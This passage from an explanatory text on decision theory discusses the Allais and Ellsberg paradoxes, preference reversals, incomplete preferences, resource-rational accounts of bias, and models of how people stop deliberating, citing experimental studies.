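| D | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |

The first choice is between A and B, the second between C and D. Many people choose A and D. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, the smaller prize u and the larger prize v. Preferring A to B then means that

u > 0.89u + 0.10v, so 0.11u > 0.10v.

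Preferring D to C means 0.10v > 0.11u. No values of u and v satisfy both inequalities. The choices violate the independence axiom, under which the first column shouldn't affect either choice because it is the same for both options in each pair.

Of 159 students who answered both questions hypothetically, 38.4% chose A and D, and 7.5% made the opposite violation, B and C. Other students made a single choice for real money. Of those offered A or B, 56.0% took A, but only 31.8% of those offered C or D took C. When the prizes were a hundred times smaller, the figures were 14.8% and 5.1%. Some economists had argued that people would become consistent once enough money was at stake, but here the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 24. (With small prizes it could hardly have been large, since so few people took A.)

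The Allais pattern doesn't always appear. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called it fragile. It is likely, for example, when the prizes are large and hypothetical or when the middle prize is close to the top one. A small distortion may also be enough to produce it. In one well-known version, 82% of people made one of the common choices and 83% made the other. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) calculates that changing the probabilities in the independence axiom by 0.02 would be enough to reconcile the axiom with choices like these.

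A related pattern, the common ratio effect, is in dispute. In this pattern, someone prefers a sure payment to a gamble but switches to the gamble when the chance of winning either one is cut by the same factor. Random errors can produce a similar pattern even in a person who maximizes expected utility. Suppose she prefers the sure payment. Cutting the chances brings the two expected utilities closer together, so she makes more errors, and she might pick her preferred option 90% of the time in the first choice and 60% in the second. An experimenter who compared the percentages would wrongly report a violation of expected utility. In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value the options instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect.

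Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can be biased too. They prefer to count a violation only when the majority choice switches, which slips like these wouldn't cause. By that test, 41% of 143 studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse. But in McGranaghan and colleagues' data both figures are 10%, which suggests the effect depends heavily on the prizes and probabilities experimenters pick.

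Some defenders of expected utility say the table leaves something out. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that a person who passes up a nearly certain prize and gets nothing also feels frustrated. If u is 8, v is 10, and getting nothing from B has a utility of −20, then A is worth 8 and B 7.92, while C is worth 0.88 and D 1. Choosing A and D therefore maximizes expected utility after all.

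### The Ellsberg choices

Allais's problem gives all the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that challenge the idea that people assign probabilities to events. In the version on EconPort, a website with software for economics experiments, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A correct bet on the color of one ball drawn from the urn pays $100.

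In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which would imply that their probability for black is below 1/3. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both of these bets win on yellow, so this preference would imply that their probability for black is above 1/3. Changing the utilities doesn't remove the contradiction, as long as winning is better than losing. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, but he considered the behavior deliberate and orderly.

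A rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 reproduces this pattern of choices. The agent keeps a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility under any of them. If the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the agent prefers a bet on red, which has a 1/3 chance of winning, to a bet on black, which could have no chance. It also prefers "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance, to "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as 1/3. A designer could build this rule into a robot that stores an interval instead of a single probability.

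It doesn't explain everybody. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested 708 Americans with two urns of red and blue balls, one divided equally and the other in an unknown mixture. In one bet, the participant named a color and drew a ball from the equal urn, with a 50% chance of winning. In another, she drew two balls from the unknown urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and won if they matched. If a proportion p of the balls is red, the chance of a match is

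p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below 1/2. Even so, 54.9% of participants put a higher value on the first bet, and the average values were $1.18 and $1.01. The worst prior can't justify this, because even the worst mixture gives the two-ball bet a 50% chance. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Lazarus trace much of the effect to a dislike of complexity.

Other experiments give different results. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that somebody else usually knows what is in the unknown urn, and it can be sensible not to bet against someone who knows more. When Chen removed that difference in information, people preferred the ambiguous bet.

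In *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), 154 participants repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. The probability of one state was 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 13% of participants made choices perfectly consistent with maximizing any well-behaved utility function. For 29%, shrinking the budgets by less than 10% would have removed every conflict with expected utility. Allowing for several priors raised that share to 68%. But choices in a matching experiment with known probabilities fitted expected utility no better, which means that much of the inconsistency is not due to ambiguity.

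### Values that depend on the question

The site manager's answers about late delivery gave a utility of 7 by one method and 8.2 by another. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people produce conflicts of this kind in a predictable direction. A typical pair of bets in this research is:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

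Many people choose a safer bet over a long shot with almost the same average gain ($3.86 and $3.85), but ask a higher price for the long shot. Someone who would sell the safer bet for $4 and the long shot for $7 treats each bet as equal to its price. She also prefers the safer bet to the long shot and $7 to $4, so her preferences run in a circle. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but got the same reversals.

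One explanation is that people work out a value when asked, rather than looking up one they already hold, and the form of the question affects what they attend to. Asking for a price draws attention to the $16, while asking for a choice draws it to the chance of winning. In a 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, students first considered paying a price made from the last digits of their social security number. Those with high numbers then offered considerably more for ordinary goods. Later experiments found much weaker effects, so this evidence doesn't establish that people make up their values entirely.

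The probabilities people assign may also depend on how they are asked. According to *What I Disbelieve* (2026), slightly over half of the participants in 40 earlier Ellsberg experiments avoided ambiguity, but only 6.4% did so when participants rated how strongly they disbelieved each result. The bets may have distorted people's beliefs, or people may have thought red and black equally likely and just disliked betting on black.

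### Options a person can't rank

A utility table ranks every pair of outcomes, because for any two numbers either one is higher or they are equal. Thoma gives examples of people whose preferences leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Someone who has always lived in Germany may have no preference between living in Nebraska and Wyoming, because she has never considered the question. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance, and who still can't rank the two after thinking about it for a long time.

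He isn't indifferent either. If he were, any small improvement to one option would settle the matter, but a slightly better posting in the Resistance plainly wouldn't.

Economists who define preference as a disposition to choose can deny that a man torn between joining the Resistance and caring for his mother has a gap in his preferences, since he would do one or the other if he had to. But this definition doesn't distinguish being torn from being indifferent. Another approach requires only that his preferences could be completed consistently. If joining the Resistance has a utility of 10, one completion might put caring for his mother at 6 and another at 14. Both fit all the preferences he has, so neither is his utility function.

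Gaps in preferences can cost people money. Suppose the woman in Germany has a job offer in Nebraska with a $100 bonus. She can't rank it against a job in Wyoming, so she may agree to swap. She also can't rank the Wyoming job against the Nebraska job without the bonus, so she may swap again and end up with the original job minus the $100. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap, but then her choice depends on her past as well as on the options in front of her.

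### Do people have utility functions?

The bridge robot's designer can print out the robot's basic utilities, but nobody can print out a person's, including the person herself. Even if brain activity measures how much she wants each option, as some economists hold, it wouldn't show which things she values for their own sake. If she has always been thrifty, she may not know whether she values thrift itself or the security it brings.

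A person's values change in ways nobody has reduced to a rule. She may take a job for the money and come to love the work, or read a novel and decide she has been unfair to her father.

Kaj Sotala, in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, argues that utility functions suit designed agents better than people. Sotala grants that some enormously complicated utility function could represent a person's preferences, but so could many other models, and the question is which one is most useful. A designer wants a machine to be predictable and have stable preferences, and a utility function helps with that. People lack that predictability and stability, so the model encourages false expectations about them. Sotala quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that classical theories don't explain where utilities come from, why they change, or what happens while a person deliberates.

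One reader replied that very simple utility models predict a good deal, for example that people buy less of something when its price rises and that rent controls cause shortages. Sotala agreed that the model can be useful, as long as people remember that it is a simplification.

Anyone's behavior can be described as maximizing a utility function. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever a person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. But we must already know what she will do to write down this function, so it can't predict her choices, and the numbers play no part in producing them.

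More serious attempts to save the theory can have the same problem. Adding frustration to the Allais table was reasonable, but if we may add anything we like, no choice can break the axioms. A person with circular preferences among pizza toppings could say that onion offered instead of mushroom is a different outcome from onion offered instead of pineapple. Thoma reports the philosopher John Broome's answer, that the theory needs further rules about which differences a rational person may care about. Fairness seems to be one such difference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than hand it to either of her children. It would be odd to call her irrational, though a table that lists only who gets the treat can't represent her preference. But Broome's rules are judgments about value, which expected utility theory was supposed to leave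 to the agent.

A function fitted to a person's choices is informative about that person if it makes few distinctions and predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it. For many people, a function fitted to their grocery shopping would meet both conditions, but one fitted to their career choices might not.

### A standard for choices

Expected utility theory can be right about how people should choose even if they don't choose that way. Thoma notes that a person who is bad at estimating utilities might do better by the theory's standard if she followed a rule of thumb.

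The experiments then show people making mistakes, and some people agree that they made them. Savage made the common Allais choices when he first saw the problem. After laying out the options by numbered ticket, much like the table of balls, he noticed that most tickets made no difference and changed one of his answers. In a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, many participants said they wanted to follow axioms of this kind and revised choices that broke them.

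But Allais thought a rational person could prefer certainty in this way. His argument, as Mongin (2019) emphasizes in *The Allais paradox*, was about "the rational man". Whether such violations are errors has long been debated (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine 2026, *Reconsidering mistakes*). Savage's change of mind doesn't settle the debate, since a person can also be talked out of a sound judgment.

### Biases as economical thinking

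Resource-rational models apply the idea behind bounded optimality to people, and explain some biases as a good use of limited time and computing power. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, among others, have used these models to explain anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to the number a person started from.

Suppose the right answer is 100, and a person starts from 60 because somebody has just mentioned that number. Each adjustment halves her remaining error. If she loses 1 unit of utility for every point of error in her final answer and 3 units for every adjustment, the first three adjustments are worth making, because they reduce her error by 20, 10 and 5 points. The fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so she should stop at 95. If she starts from 140, she should stop at 105. Her answers are biased toward the starting number, but adjusting further would lose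 her more utility than it gained.

Under the model, the bias should also shrink as the stakes rise. If every point of error carried a penalty of 100, she should make ten adjustments and end within 0.04 of the right answer. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested anchoring and three other biases with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Very high stakes made the students take 40% longer to respond, but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

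One possible defense of the model is that the students had no better method to spend the extra time on. This may be right, but researchers would have to specify in advance which methods people have, because otherwise they could choose a list that makes almost any bias look efficient. The Allais experiment also fits this defense poorly, since larger prizes made people think a little longer and violate the axiom more.

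### Being one's own designer

In decision analysis, a person lists her options, assigns probabilities and utilities to their possible outcomes, and calculates the expected utility of each option. She may use the standard gamble to find the utilities. For that one decision, she supplies the probabilities and utilities herself, as the designer does for the robot.

Thoma gives the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. Suppose the year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home has a utility of 100. If the probability that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5, going has an expected utility of 110, so the decision-maker should go. Going is better whenever that probability is above about 0.44, so a decision-maker who isn't sure whether it is 0.4 or 0.6 should probably have somebody inspect the hull.

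Unlike the bridge robot, she can object to her table. If the answer is "go" and she feels dismayed, she may realize that she left out how much she would miss her friends. She can then change the 200, or decide that she was only nervous and go anyway. The method has no rule for choosing between these responses, and she could keep adjusting the numbers until they supported what she wanted to do. Her numbers also come from the same kind of questioning that produced the reversals between choices and prices. An analyst can ask her the same question in several ways and show her where her answers conflict, but she has to resolve the conflicts herself.

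### How people stop deliberating

People usually stop deliberating without first deciding how long to think. Sotala describes a model of this, decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this model, a person's attention moves from one possible result to another, and each result adds weight to one of the options. When an option's weight reaches a threshold, the person chooses that option.

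In a simplified version, someone is choosing between two apartments. Each thought that comes to her favors the better one with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.4. She stops when one is ahead by a set number of thoughts:

| Lead needed | Average number of thoughts | Chance of picking the better apartment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% |
| 10 | 48 | 98% |

Habit gives the familiar option a head start. Say a person is choosing between two apartments and already lives in the worse one, which therefore starts two thoughts ahead. This head start lowers her chance of picking the better apartment from 77% to 37% if she decides once one option leads by 3 thoughts, but only from 98% to 96% if she waits for a lead of 10. A deadline has the same kind of effect as needing only a small lead, so people in a hurry tend to stay with what they know.

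People choosing among many options often satisfice, which means they take the first one that meets an aspiration level. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the idea, suggested that they lower the level if they find no option that meets it. In a 2011 experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, participants searched lists of sums for the largest total. Most worked through the list in order and stopped once they found a total above a certain level, which changed with the kind of list.

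Like the robot with the ten-second limit, a person stops at her threshold without asking whether it is the right one. But people seem to adjust their thresholds only roughly. In Gneezy and colleagues' Nairobi experiment with real money, making the prizes a hundred times larger raised the median decision time from 118 seconds to 137.

A person can also reopen a decision, which the robot does only if it is programmed to. She may reconsider the apartment after signing the lease, or notice that she spends too long on menus and resolve to order the first dish she likes. Nobody programmed when she will notice this, and she may forget the resolution by the next dinner, whereas the robot's limit stays at ten seconds until somebody edits the program.
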